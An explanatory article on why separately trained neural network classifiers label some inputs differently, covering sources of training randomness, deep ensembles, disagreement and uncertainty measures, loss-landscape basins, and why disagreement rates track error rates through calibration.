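# Why independently trained neural networks disagree on outlier and misclassified inputs, and what loss-landscape geometry explains

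## Training runs, ensembles and how disagreement is measured

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, trucks and ships. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the classifier reproduces the labels in a set of examples. Because this procedure uses random numbers, training the same network twice on the same examples produces two different sets of weights, and usually two classifiers that have nearly the same accuracy but label some inputs differently.

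These differences make results in machine learning hard to reproduce. They may also be informative. If several copies of a network give conflicting answers about a photograph, perhaps none of the answers deserves much trust. A popular explanation attributes the differences to the geometry of the space of possible weights. Testing it requires a precise measure of disagreement and a clear definition of that geometry.

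### How a run works and where chance enters

A neural network that classifies images multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

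Training starts from random weights because hidden units (the intermediate nodes of the network) that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct labels. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. With 512 images per batch and 500 passes through the data, training took roughly 49,000 steps.

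A run is one complete training of a network. The program draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the examples before every pass. Many recipes also randomly crop or mirror the images (data augmentation), or switch off random hidden units during training (dropout). All these draws come from a random number generator. A single starting number, the seed, determines the generator's output, so two runs with the same recipe and seed get the same draws.

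Training runs that are set up identically may still end up different because of the hardware. Computers round every intermediate result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps eight digits, adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 twice leaves 10,000,000, whereas adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then 10,000,000 gives 10,000,001. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that graphics processors split long sums into parts that they compute in parallel, and the result depends on the order in which the parts are combined. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of only 0.003% in the output of one operation, but that is enough to affect a network's predictions. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) removed every other source of randomness and got identical predictions from run to run on an ordinary processor,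 but not on the specialised chips that people normally use for training.

Summers and Dinneen measured the effect of each source of variation by holding the others constant and training 100 networks for each condition. Pairs of networks gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, 10.7% when only the augmentation varied, and 10.5% when only rounding in the graphics library varied. Varying everything at once also gave 10.7%, so any one source produces nearly the full amount of disagreement and their effects are not additive. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability in training, which magnifies differences in the weights whatever their origin. Their small language model behaved the same way, with 17.3% disagreement from initial weights alone and 17.4% from all sources together.

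Other comparisons give conflicting results. Bhojanapalli's group found that fixing the initial weights reduced disagreement, while fixing the data order alone had no effect. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, notes that Bouthillier and colleagues had reported the reverse ranking, and that the result of Summers and Dinneen depends on how long the training lasts. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, found a similar dependence on training length in a small two-class network. The sources of randomness had visibly different effects after two passes through the data, but much of that difference had disappeared after fifty.

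Results from larger and newer systems are also mixed. For language models with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of the final loss of 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order vary, 0.0076 when only initial weights vary and 0.0072 when only data order varies. This fits the pattern, although five models per condition are too few to rank the sources. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found clearer differences in image generators, using a score for overall picture quality. The random noise added at each training step reproduced 77% of the full spread between runs, initial weights 67% and data order 51%. Retraining 24 times with only hardware rounding varying showed that rounding did not drive the spread. A quality score is much coarser than a label-by-label comparison, so this does not contradict the result for classifiers, but it does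 mean that we cannot assume hardware noise matters equally everywhere.

### Deep ensembles

Since separate runs make somewhat different mistakes, it can pay to combine them. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, already showed that groups of similar networks classify with fewer errors than one. The version that most current work uses comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, the members, which start from different random weights and train separately. For an input x, the ensemble averages the probabilities of its M members:

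P(c | x) = (1/M) Σ P_m(c | x),

where P_m(c | x) is the probability that member m gives to class c. The recommended default was five members.

An older method called bagging trains each member on its own random resample of the training data. A resample of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because some are drawn more than once. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on resamples made their networks worse, and that random initialization and shuffling provided enough variety. The members of a deep ensemble are therefore all trained on the same data, and their differences come from randomness in training.

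Deep ensembles were designed to improve both accuracy and the reliability of predicted probabilities. Single networks tend to be overconfident, and the main alternative at the time, the Bayesian neural network, is slower and harder to train because it has to learn a probability distribution over weights. Deep ensembles did as well or better with few additions to ordinary training. A decade later, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe them as the de facto gold standard, but note that five members require five times as much computation as one and that the advantage shrinks once the confidence of the individual networks has been corrected.

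### Counting disagreements

The simplest comparison between two networks ignores their probabilities and looks only at their labels. The disagreement rate is the fraction of inputs to which the two assign different labels:

disagreement rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f₁(xₙ) ≠ f₂(xₙ)].

Here N is the number of inputs, f₁(xₙ) and f₂(xₙ) are the labels that the two networks predict for input xₙ, and the bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. The same quantity is sometimes called churn. The formula contains no correct labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled data.

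Accuracy constrains the disagreement rate only loosely. Two networks cannot differ on an input unless at least one of them is wrong, so if both have an error rate ε, they disagree on at most 2ε of the inputs. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they disagree on none. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) starts from this range. For classifiers with 90% accuracy, it runs from 0 to 20%. The 10.7% disagreement in Summers and Dinneen's experiment falls near the middle, close to the error rate, which is a recurring pattern with its own explanation. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise that the disagreement rate also misses differences in confidence, which can be considerable even when two networks agree on nearly every label.

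A disagreement rate compares two networks over many inputs. The matching quantity for a single input over many networks is the vote share, the fraction of runs that predict a given class. Jordan trained one CIFAR-10 recipe 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged about 94.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, but results on individual images varied far more. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. Both were correct in 21.8% of runs, close to the 22.0% expected if the two results were independent. Because results on different images are nearly independent, their variations average out over the 10,000 test images, and overall accuracy changes little between runs.

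Vote shares lead directly to the chance that two runs disagree on a particular input. Write p_c for the vote share of class c. Two independent runs both predict c with probability p_c × p_c, so the chance that they agree on some class or other is the sum of these squares, and the chance that they disagree is

1 − Σ p_c².

With two classes and vote shares q and 1 − q, this becomes 2q(1 − q). It is zero when all runs agree and peaks at one half when they split evenly. Averaging it over inputs gives the expected disagreement rate for the data set.

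The formula requires the share of runs that chose each class, not just the share that chose the correct one. For Jordan's first image, 63.8% of the runs were wrong. If they all chose the same wrong class, two runs would disagree with probability 0.46. If they were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the probability would be 0.82. The formula also understates disagreement within small ensembles, because it includes each member paired with itself. When five members split four to one, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, which is 40%, but the formula gives 32% from the observed shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

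### Two kinds of uncertainty

Votes can split for different reasons. A photograph may be so blurred that it could equally well show a cat or a dog, or it may be sharp but show an animal that hardly appears in the training data. The first case is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself, and the second is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) introduced these standard terms to many in the field in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. More training examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The line between them depends partly on the set-up, since a better camera would remove the blur. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the usual way of separating the two a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either,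 depending on the model and the measurements it uses.

That usual way relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution P is:

H(P) = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and for two classes it peaks at ln 2, about 0.69, when each has one half. For a deep ensemble one computes two things: the entropy of the averaged prediction, which stands for total uncertainty, and the average of the members' own entropies, which stands for the aleatoric part. The difference stands for the epistemic part:

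mutual-information score = H(averaged prediction) − average of the members' H.

The name comes from information theory. The score is the average amount of information an outcome gives about which member's distribution produced it. If all members predict the same distribution, the outcome gives no such information and the score is zero.

Suppose one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) for cat and dog, and another predicts (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the score is the difference, 0.368. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's entropy is also 0.693, so the score is 0.

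| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |

The score can differ greatly from a count of label disagreements. In the last row, the two members predict different labels, but their probabilities are nearly identical, so the score is close to zero. When an input is itself ambiguous, trivial differences between runs are enough to flip the label. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, therefore object to reading the disagreement rate as epistemic uncertainty, because it reflects total uncertainty, including noise.

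Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the mutual-information score but dispute its interpretation. Suppose the members of a very large ensemble give probabilities for "cat" that are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. One would want an epistemic measure to be highest here, but the score is only 0.19 nats. That is about half the value for the two members at 0.9 and 0.1, and well below the 0.69 nats that results when half the members are certain of "cat" and half are certain of "dog". Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the average entropy is only the ensemble's estimate of the noise, and that this estimate is poor exactly when the members have learned little about the input. With five or ten members, the estimates are rough in any case. The score seems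 safest to read as a measure of how much the members' probabilities differ. Experiments have to establish whether that difference tracks what the networks have failed to learn.

### The loss landscape and the popular account

A network's loss landscape is the surface formed by its training loss at every possible setting of its weights. If the network had only two weights, each setting would be a point on a map, and the loss would be the height of the ground there. Real networks have millions of weights or more, so the map has millions of dimensions, but the same idea applies. A training run starts at a random point and moves gradually downhill until it reaches low ground.

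A basin is a region of low loss within which straight lines between solutions stay low. To follow such a line from one trained network to another, one blends their weights. A quarter of the way along, each weight is three quarters of the first network's value plus one quarter of the second's; at the midpoint, it is the plain average. Nobody trains these intermediate networks. One builds them and computes their loss. The loss barrier is the largest rise along the way:

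B(θ_a, θ_b) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λθ_a + (1 − λ)θ_b) − λL(θ_a) − (1 − λ)L(θ_b) ].

Here θ_a and θ_b are the two sets of weights, L is the loss, and λ marks the position on the line between them. If the two networks have losses of 0.02 and 0.04 and the midpoint has a loss of 1.50, the barrier is at least 1.47. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses this formula and credits it to Entezari and colleagues. Some papers, including *BUMP* (2026), instead subtract the plain average of the two networks' losses. Both versions give the same barrier when the two networks have equal loss, but otherwise the plain average can give a positive barrier where there is none. For example, if the loss rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 along the line, the plain average gives a barrier of 0.1, while the weighted formula gives 0.

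A barrier near zero is the usual evidence that two networks share a basin. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) states that this inference needs an extra assumption, since low loss along the line between two networks does not show that loss is low everywhere around them. The opposite inference is firmer, because two networks with a clear barrier between them cannot lie in one basin in this sense.

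In the popular account, training runs that start from different random weights end in different basins, and networks in different basins make different predictions, which is why their disagreements are informative and why averaging their predictions helps. The best-known source is *Deep Ensembles* by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), who proposed this account to explain why random starts work so well. Gillis and Trappenberg still present it as the explanation. The account combines a claim about where runs end up in weight space with a claim about what the resulting networks predict. These claims are easy to confuse, partly because Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, while many readers take it to mean a place in the landscape. However, a barrier is a property of the loss in weight space, and networks at different points in that space can make identical predictions,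 as happens when a network's hidden units are reordered.

The loss-landscape account also describes whole networks, not their predictions on individual images. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with 90% accuracy, separated by a loss barrier, still give the same label to about nine images in ten, and the account doesn't show which images they disagree on.

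## Which inputs trained networks disagree on

Since two networks can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong, the disagreement rate depends on how their errors overlap. Suppose the networks have error rates ε₁ and ε₂. Let s be the share of inputs that both get wrong with the same label, and d the share that both get wrong with different labels. Exactly one network is then wrong on a share ε₁ + ε₂ − 2(s + d) of the inputs. The networks disagree on all of these and also on the share d, which gives

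disagreement rate = ε₁ + ε₂ − 2s − d.

If each network has an error rate of 10%, the possibilities include these:

| How the errors overlap | s | d | Exactly one wrong | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, same wrong labels | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same inputs, always different wrong labels | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Half the errors in common, same wrong labels | 5% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
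| No errors in common | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

A disagreement rate of 10% could mean that the networks fail on exactly the same inputs but never give the same wrong answer, or that they share half their errors and agree on those. Telling these cases apart requires checking, for each input, whether the networks all get it wrong and whether they choose the same wrong label. A separate question is whether the inputs they disagree on are atypical, meaning poorly represented in the training data because they are rare, ambiguous or otherwise unusual.

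### How far the errors overlap

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured how much networks' errors overlap on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained variants of one network, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the initial weights, the data order, the learning rate or the architecture (the arrangement of layers). Thirteen of these networks, with an average accuracy of 69%, were all right on 48.2% of the 50,000 validation images and all wrong on 14.3%. On the remaining 37.5%, some networks were right and others wrong. If the errors had been independent and every image equally hard, all thirteen would have been right on less than 1% of the images and all wrong on practically none.

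For each pair of networks, they computed a score called error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Here o is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and e is the value o would have if the two erred independently. The score is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete overlap. The measured score was about 0.7. At 69% accuracy, this means that exactly one of the two networks is right on roughly 13% of the images, compared with 43% if their errors were independent. Each network also gets wrong about four fifths of the images that the other gets wrong.

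A shared design does not explain this agreement. Networks with different architectures were about as consistent with each other as networks that differed only through rounding in the hardware. Meding and colleagues also compared eleven radically different systems. On 46.0% of the images at least ten of the eleven were right, and on another 11.5% at least ten were wrong.

Two runs that differ only in their seed are independent draws from the same training recipe, so their errors overlap only because some images are easy for nearly all runs and others are hard for nearly all of them. This conclusion follows less directly for networks of different designs, so Meding's group removed the images that every network got right or every network got wrong. On the remaining images, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases close to zero. The selection itself causes part of that fall, because it removes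 only images that any two of the networks both got right or both got wrong.

The same division into easy and hard images is visible throughout training. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet 27 times and recorded how many runs classified each image correctly after each pass through the data. The answers were random at first, but after a few passes, all runs got most images wrong and the same small group right. As training continued, the runs learned the other images in nearly the same order. The pattern also appeared in 100 text classifiers that sorted programming questions by topic, and in runs trained on separate parts of a data set. It disappeared on some artificial images and when Hacohen's group shuffled the labels at random, so the training method alone doesn't produce it.

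These counts don't show whether the networks choose the same wrong label. To find out, Hacohen and colleagues measured the share of networks that chose the most common label for each image, whether or not it was correct. They found that the networks gave almost the same answers even when they were wrong. With 1,000 classes, wrong answers would rarely match by chance, so many of the images that every network gets wrong are probably shared errors, meaning that every network gives them the same wrong label. Hacohen and colleagues presented these results in histograms, which don't give an exact proportion.

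The number of inputs that count as contested also depends on how many networks one compares, because a single differing prediction is enough. Suppose 95% of runs predict one class for an input and 5% predict another. Two runs then have a 9.5% chance of disagreeing on it, but in a group of thirteen, there is a 49% chance that at least one run predicts the second class. This helps explain why *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports conflicting predictions on up to about 50% of inputs, even among models of similar accuracy. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well.) Such a figure is compatible with a much lower disagreement rate between any two models.

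### Whether the contested inputs are atypical

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, used disagreement directly as a measure of how atypical an example is. They ranked the examples in four image collections by five methods:

- **Adversarial robustness:** the size of the smallest deliberately chosen change to the image that alters its predicted class.
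- **Holdout retraining:** how much a network's prediction changes after further training on data that do not contain the example.
- **Ensemble agreement:** how close the predicted probabilities of different networks are, averaged over all pairs. For a single pair, the distance they used is the same as the mutual-information score.
- **Confidence:** the highest class probability, averaged over the networks.
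- **Private training:** how much noise one can add during training, to stop the network from memorising individual examples, before it fails on this one.

The rankings were strongly correlated on all four collections. Agreement and confidence matched best, which is unsurprising because both come from the same kind of ensemble. Adversarial robustness correlated most strongly with these two on ImageNet, which is more informative because measuring robustness requires no comparison between networks.

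All five rankings come from neural networks, so they could have little to do with what people consider unusual. To test this, Carlini and colleagues showed 400 people grids of nine images from one class and asked them to pick either the best or the worst example. The images they picked as worst were mostly those ranked as poorly represented. On handwritten digits, 25% of the images picked as worst were among the tenth with the lowest adversarial robustness, compared with 10% expected by chance.

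The networks in the study's ensembles differed in size and training data, so an input that only large networks can learn would count as contested even if two runs of the same recipe never disagreed on it. Carlini's group also tried ranking examples by how early a network learns them, but abandoned this because the order changed with the architecture. Hacohen's group, however, found the order highly correlated across architectures. Both findings can hold if the correlation is high but imperfect, and neither is evidence against the common order among runs of one architecture.

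A more direct approach is to estimate how sparse the training data are around each input. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for four tabular datasets on subjects such as income, credit and criminal justice in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*. They measured disagreement as the variance of the probabilities that seven classifiers gave to a particular class. Disagreement was 1.6 to 2.0 times as high in the sparsest fifth of the data as in the densest fifth. However, the rank correlation between sparsity and disagreement was only 0.19 to 0.24, where 1 means that both rank the inputs identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

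So disagreement rises where data are sparse, but sparsity poorly predicts disagreement on any individual input. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the density score was a rough estimate whose rank correlation with six standard density measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.82. The seven classifiers were of different types, including decision trees and neural networks, so the result may not carry over exactly to networks that share an architecture and training procedure.

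Unusual inputs can also produce unanimous errors, which is another reason to expect a weak correlation. Meding's group asked eight people, who didn't know how the networks had done, to describe 300 ImageNet images. The networks averaged 61% accuracy on images that showed their objects normally and 34% on images that showed them very oddly. As oddness increased, the share of images that all networks got right fell and the share that all got wrong rose. Disagreement peaks between these extremes, where an input is hard enough for some runs to fail but not so hard that all of them do.

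Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, found a way to distinguish hard inputs on which training runs disagree from those that every run misclassifies. After each layer of a network, they found the 30 training examples whose representations at that layer were closest to the input's, and took a majority vote of their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote always matches the network's final answer. If the depth is large, the vote doesn't settle on that answer until the last layers.

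Baldock's group trained 25 networks on the same full training set, measured the prediction depth in one of them, and compared it with the vote shares among the other 24. Inputs with a small depth got nearly the same answer from every network, and inputs with a large depth got much less consistent answers. In a larger experiment, they trained 250 networks on random 90% portions of the data, and found that the consistency at small depths held whether or not the common answer was correct. They could also compare the depth of an image when it was in the training set with its depth when it was held out. This produced four extremes:

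| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Typical cases | Answers of different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Clear examples of their class | Consistent and nearly always right |
| Small | Large | Mislabelled images, or images that look like another class | Consistent and nearly always wrong |
| Large | Small | Images that resemble both their own class and another | Inconsistent and often wrong |
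| Large | Large | Corrupted images and rare sub-groups | Inconsistent, strongly dependent on the run |

The 250 networks differed in both their training data and their seeds, so some of the inconsistency in this table comes from the data. The experiment with 25 networks shows that different seeds alone also produce inconsistent answers at large depths.

### Rare inputs

Runs tend to split on inputs of a rare kind, because the correct answer may depend on very few training examples. The best evidence comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of a training set, so that every example was present for some networks and absent for others. This allowed them to measure how far the networks memorise an example:

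memorisation = P(correct label | example in the training set) − P(correct label | example left out).

A network recognises a typical picture of a bee whether or not it was trained on that picture, so the picture has a value near 0. Pictures with values near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had values of 0.3 or more.

Feldman and Zhang calculated the same difference for test images, to measure how much each training image helps with each test image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image was memorised and raised the probability of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on just one training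 image. When they removed the training images in these pairs and trained again, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from those 888 images.

This experiment measured accuracy, but its results also show that networks disagreed on some test images. If networks were unanimously right or unanimously wrong about a test image in each condition, with and without its training partner, the partner's effect could only be 0, 100 or −100 percentage points. More than 80% of the effects Feldman and Zhang found were below 40 points, so some networks must have been right and others wrong in at least one condition. Larger effects almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. The networks had also trained on different random portions of the data, which will account for some of the disagreement.

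Networks sometimes agree on rare inputs. Among Baldock's pictures of birds, small garden birds were easiest, and the runs disagreed on unclear photographs and rare sub-groups. But they tended to make the same error on birds in flight against a blue sky, because these looked like airplanes. Networks can also agree on a rare input if it was in the training set. Carlini's group found a "shirt" that looked like a dress, which their networks had memorised and labelled with high confidence. Agreement on a training example is therefore weak evidence that it is typical.

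### Ambiguous inputs

Training runs also tend to disagree on ambiguous inputs, but much less reliably than people do. The cleanest test comes from Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, because they compared networks that differed only in their random seeds. They showed real handwritten digits and artificial blends of two digits to about six people per image, who said which digits each image might show and could answer "unsure". They trained three small network designs with six seeds each and measured how much the probability of the correct label varied late in training, when most of the variation came from differences between seeds.

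The probabilities from networks trained on the majority label varied more on images that more people were unsure about, with rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.46. On the real digits, the correlations rose to between 0.41 and 0.61 when the training labels reflected the full spread of human answers. There was almost no correlation when the training labels for the blended digits came from another model. Among individual images, Pavlovic and colleagues found the most variation on those with two reasonable readings, and less on very noisy images and those with obvious annotator mistakes.

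Other results suggest that networks all agree on many images that people find ambiguous. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight classifiers from three families with the votes of human annotators. About 50 people had labeled each CIFAR-10 test image. The classifiers disagreed on 7% of the images that the annotators agreed on and 22% of the images that divided the annotators. For photographs of facial expressions, the figures were 19% and 54%. The classifiers were thus about three times as likely to disagree on images that divided people as on images that people agreed on, but in CIFAR-10 they still all agreed on 78% of the images that divided people.

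Singh and Pakrashi regard this as a serious failure, but the figure overstates the problem. With some 50 annotators, one careless click is enough for an image to count as one that people disagreed on. On 5,044 CIFAR-10 images, people disagreed but the classifiers agreed, and the classifiers were wrong on only 8 of them. The facial expression results are more worrying, because the classifiers were wrong on 103 of 1,195 such images.

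Independently trained networks should often all agree even on images that really are ambiguous. If 70% of people would call a blurred animal a cat and 30% a dog, every network that has learned exactly these proportions still labels it "cat". Small differences between runs change the label only when the split is nearly even. This may be why Meding's group found that ambiguous labels were not the main reason ImageNet images were contested.

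*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) provides similar evidence from artificial data in which two classes overlap in a known region, so the truly ambiguous points are known in advance. Training 10,000 models on the same 8,000 points exposed fewer of the ambiguous points than training models on random 800-point resamples of that data. The models that exposed more ambiguous points therefore also had less data to learn from. Still, runs that differ only in their seeds seem able to agree on an answer that would have changed with a different sample.

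### Mislabelled inputs

On a mislabelled test image, runs usually agree on a class that differs from the label. In Baldock's experiments, such images fell into the same group as images that look like another class. If a photograph of a truck is labelled "ship", most runs will correctly predict "truck", and the evaluation will count their predictions as a shared error. These images add to s in the formula at the start of this section, so they raise every network's measured error rate without changing the disagreement rate.

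Most of the errors that all the networks make on ImageNet are real mistakes rather than the result of wrong labels. Meding's group cites an estimate that about 6% of the validation images are mislabeled, but excluding images with suspected label errors made little difference to the number that all networks got wrong.

A mislabelled image in the training set has a different effect. Baldock's group gave 40% of a training set random labels and found that networks treated the affected images as members of their true class early in training, then later learned the wrong labels. This is consistent with Feldman and Zhang's measure, in which a memorisation value near 1 for a mislabelled image means that nearly all networks trained on the image give the wrong label, and hardly any of the others do. Networks therefore disagree little about such an image if they all trained on it or if none of them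 did.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

When inputs come from a different source than the training data but still belong to a known class, the errors of different networks continue to overlap, though somewhat less than on familiar images. Meding's group cites Geirhos and colleagues, who measured error consistencies of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.67 between image classifiers on three collections of such inputs. The first value is about halfway between independence and complete overlap, and the other two are closer to complete overlap.

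Other inputs belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a dog given to networks trained to recognise digits. Both networks are wrong on these inputs by definition, so low error rates no longer limit how often they can disagree. With ε₁ and ε₂ both at 100%, the formula reduces to 1 − s, and the disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Hacohen's group tested their 27 ImageNet runs on photographs of indoor scenes from another data set, pictures from an image generator, and random coloured pixels. The runs agreed less on all three than on ordinary ImageNet images, and the less an input resembled the training data, the less they agreed. But even on random pixels, they gave the same answer more often than they would have by guessing at random.

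## Why the disagreement rate is close to the error rate

An error rate of 10% allows two networks to disagree on anything from 0 to 20% of the inputs, yet the observed figure often lands near 10%. A useful point of comparison is the rate that would result if the two networks' answers had nothing in common beyond their accuracy. Fort and colleagues worked this out for a problem with C classes. If the networks have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected disagreement rate is

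a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × (C − 2)/(C − 1).

The terms a₁(1 − a₂) and a₂(1 − a₁) cover the inputs that exactly one network gets right. The remaining term covers inputs that both get wrong, and its last factor is the chance that two wrong answers differ when each network picks at random among the wrong classes. For two ten-class networks with 90% accuracy, the disagreement rate is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 × 8/9, or about 18.9%.

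In experiments by Fort's group, even networks trained from different random starts stayed below this limit. This is expected, because some images are hard for nearly every network and the errors overlap. But that doesn't explain why the overlap is so often just large enough to bring the disagreement rate down to roughly the error rate.

### How close the two rates are

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers with the same architecture on separate parts of a training set and counted how often the two gave different labels to a test image. For 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this disagreement rate was close to the error rate of a single network, even when they used so little training data that the error rate was high. The two rates were also roughly equal for decision trees on 92 small classification tasks.

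In practice, two networks disagree with each other about as often as each one is wrong, because two opposing effects roughly cancel. If two networks are each right half the time on a ten-class problem and make their errors independently, they should match each other less often than they match the correct labels. Any tendency to share mistakes should make them match each other more often.

Jiang and colleagues then trained both networks on the same data, which should make them more alike. It did, but only slightly. They trained 100 networks per condition on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with these average results:

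| What differed between runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Across many recipes, the error rate of networks that shared their training data was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. The disagreement rate is more useful for telling good recipes from bad ones than for ranking similar ones. The squared correlation between the two rates was generally above 0.85 over all recipes, but fell to around 0.7 among recipes that all used data augmentation or all omitted it.

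The two rates also move together during training. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) retrained networks with different seeds and measured disagreement on 100,000 images from an image generator. Disagreement and error on the real test images followed very similar curves as training went on and as the training set grew. Because the two rates were measured on different images, this is evidence that they rise and fall together, but not that they are equal.

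### How calibration makes them equal

Nakkiran and Bansal found that the disagreement rate matched the error rate only on average. On many individual images, disagreement was well above the error rate, and on many others it was well below. They therefore rejected the simplest explanation for the match, that every image is either easy enough for every network to get right or so hard that every network guesses at random. If that were true, error and disagreement would be equal on every image, because a random guess matches another random guess exactly as often as it matches the correct label.

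Jiang and colleagues showed that the two rates match if the runs are class-wise calibrated, which means that among inputs where a share q of runs predicts class c, a share q belongs to c. For example, if 70% of runs label a photograph "cat" and 30% label it "dog", two randomly chosen runs disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the runs are calibrated, 70% of such photographs show cats and 30% show dogs. The runs' error rate is 30% on the cats and 70% on the dogs, so their average error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42.

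The two rates don't match on any individual photograph in this group. Disagreement is 0.42 on every one, while the error rate is 0.30 on each cat and 0.70 on each dog. This pattern ruled out the explanation based on easy and hard images.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. Consider the inputs for which a share q of runs predicts class c. A share q of these inputs belongs to c, and a run gets each of those right with probability q, so together they contribute q × q to average accuracy. The chance that two runs both predict c is also q × q. Summing over all classes and values of q shows that average accuracy equals average agreement, so the error rate equals the disagreement rate.

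If the runs are not calibrated, the equality generally breaks down. Suppose the votes still split 70 to 30, but the true proportion of cats varies:

| Share that are really cats | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Perfect calibration would also rule out shared errors, since every input that all runs call "cat" would have to be a cat. Networks do make shared errors, so calibration can only be approximate. Jiang's group proved that, even with imperfect calibration, the gap between the error rate and the disagreement rate can't exceed the calibration error, which they defined by pooling all classes and adding up the mismatches between vote shares and true proportions. For runs that differed only in their initial weights, the calibration error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030. For runs that also differed in their data,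 the figures were 0.044 and 0.012. In both cases, the calibration error was more than three times as large as the gap.

None of this explains why the votes of separate runs should be calibrated, and good learning doesn't guarantee that they will be. If 70% of a set of indistinguishable blurred photographs show cats, the best strategy is to call all of them cats. The runs would then never disagree, but their error rate would be 30%. Calibration requires the runs to split 70 to 30, as if each drew its answer at random from the true proportions.

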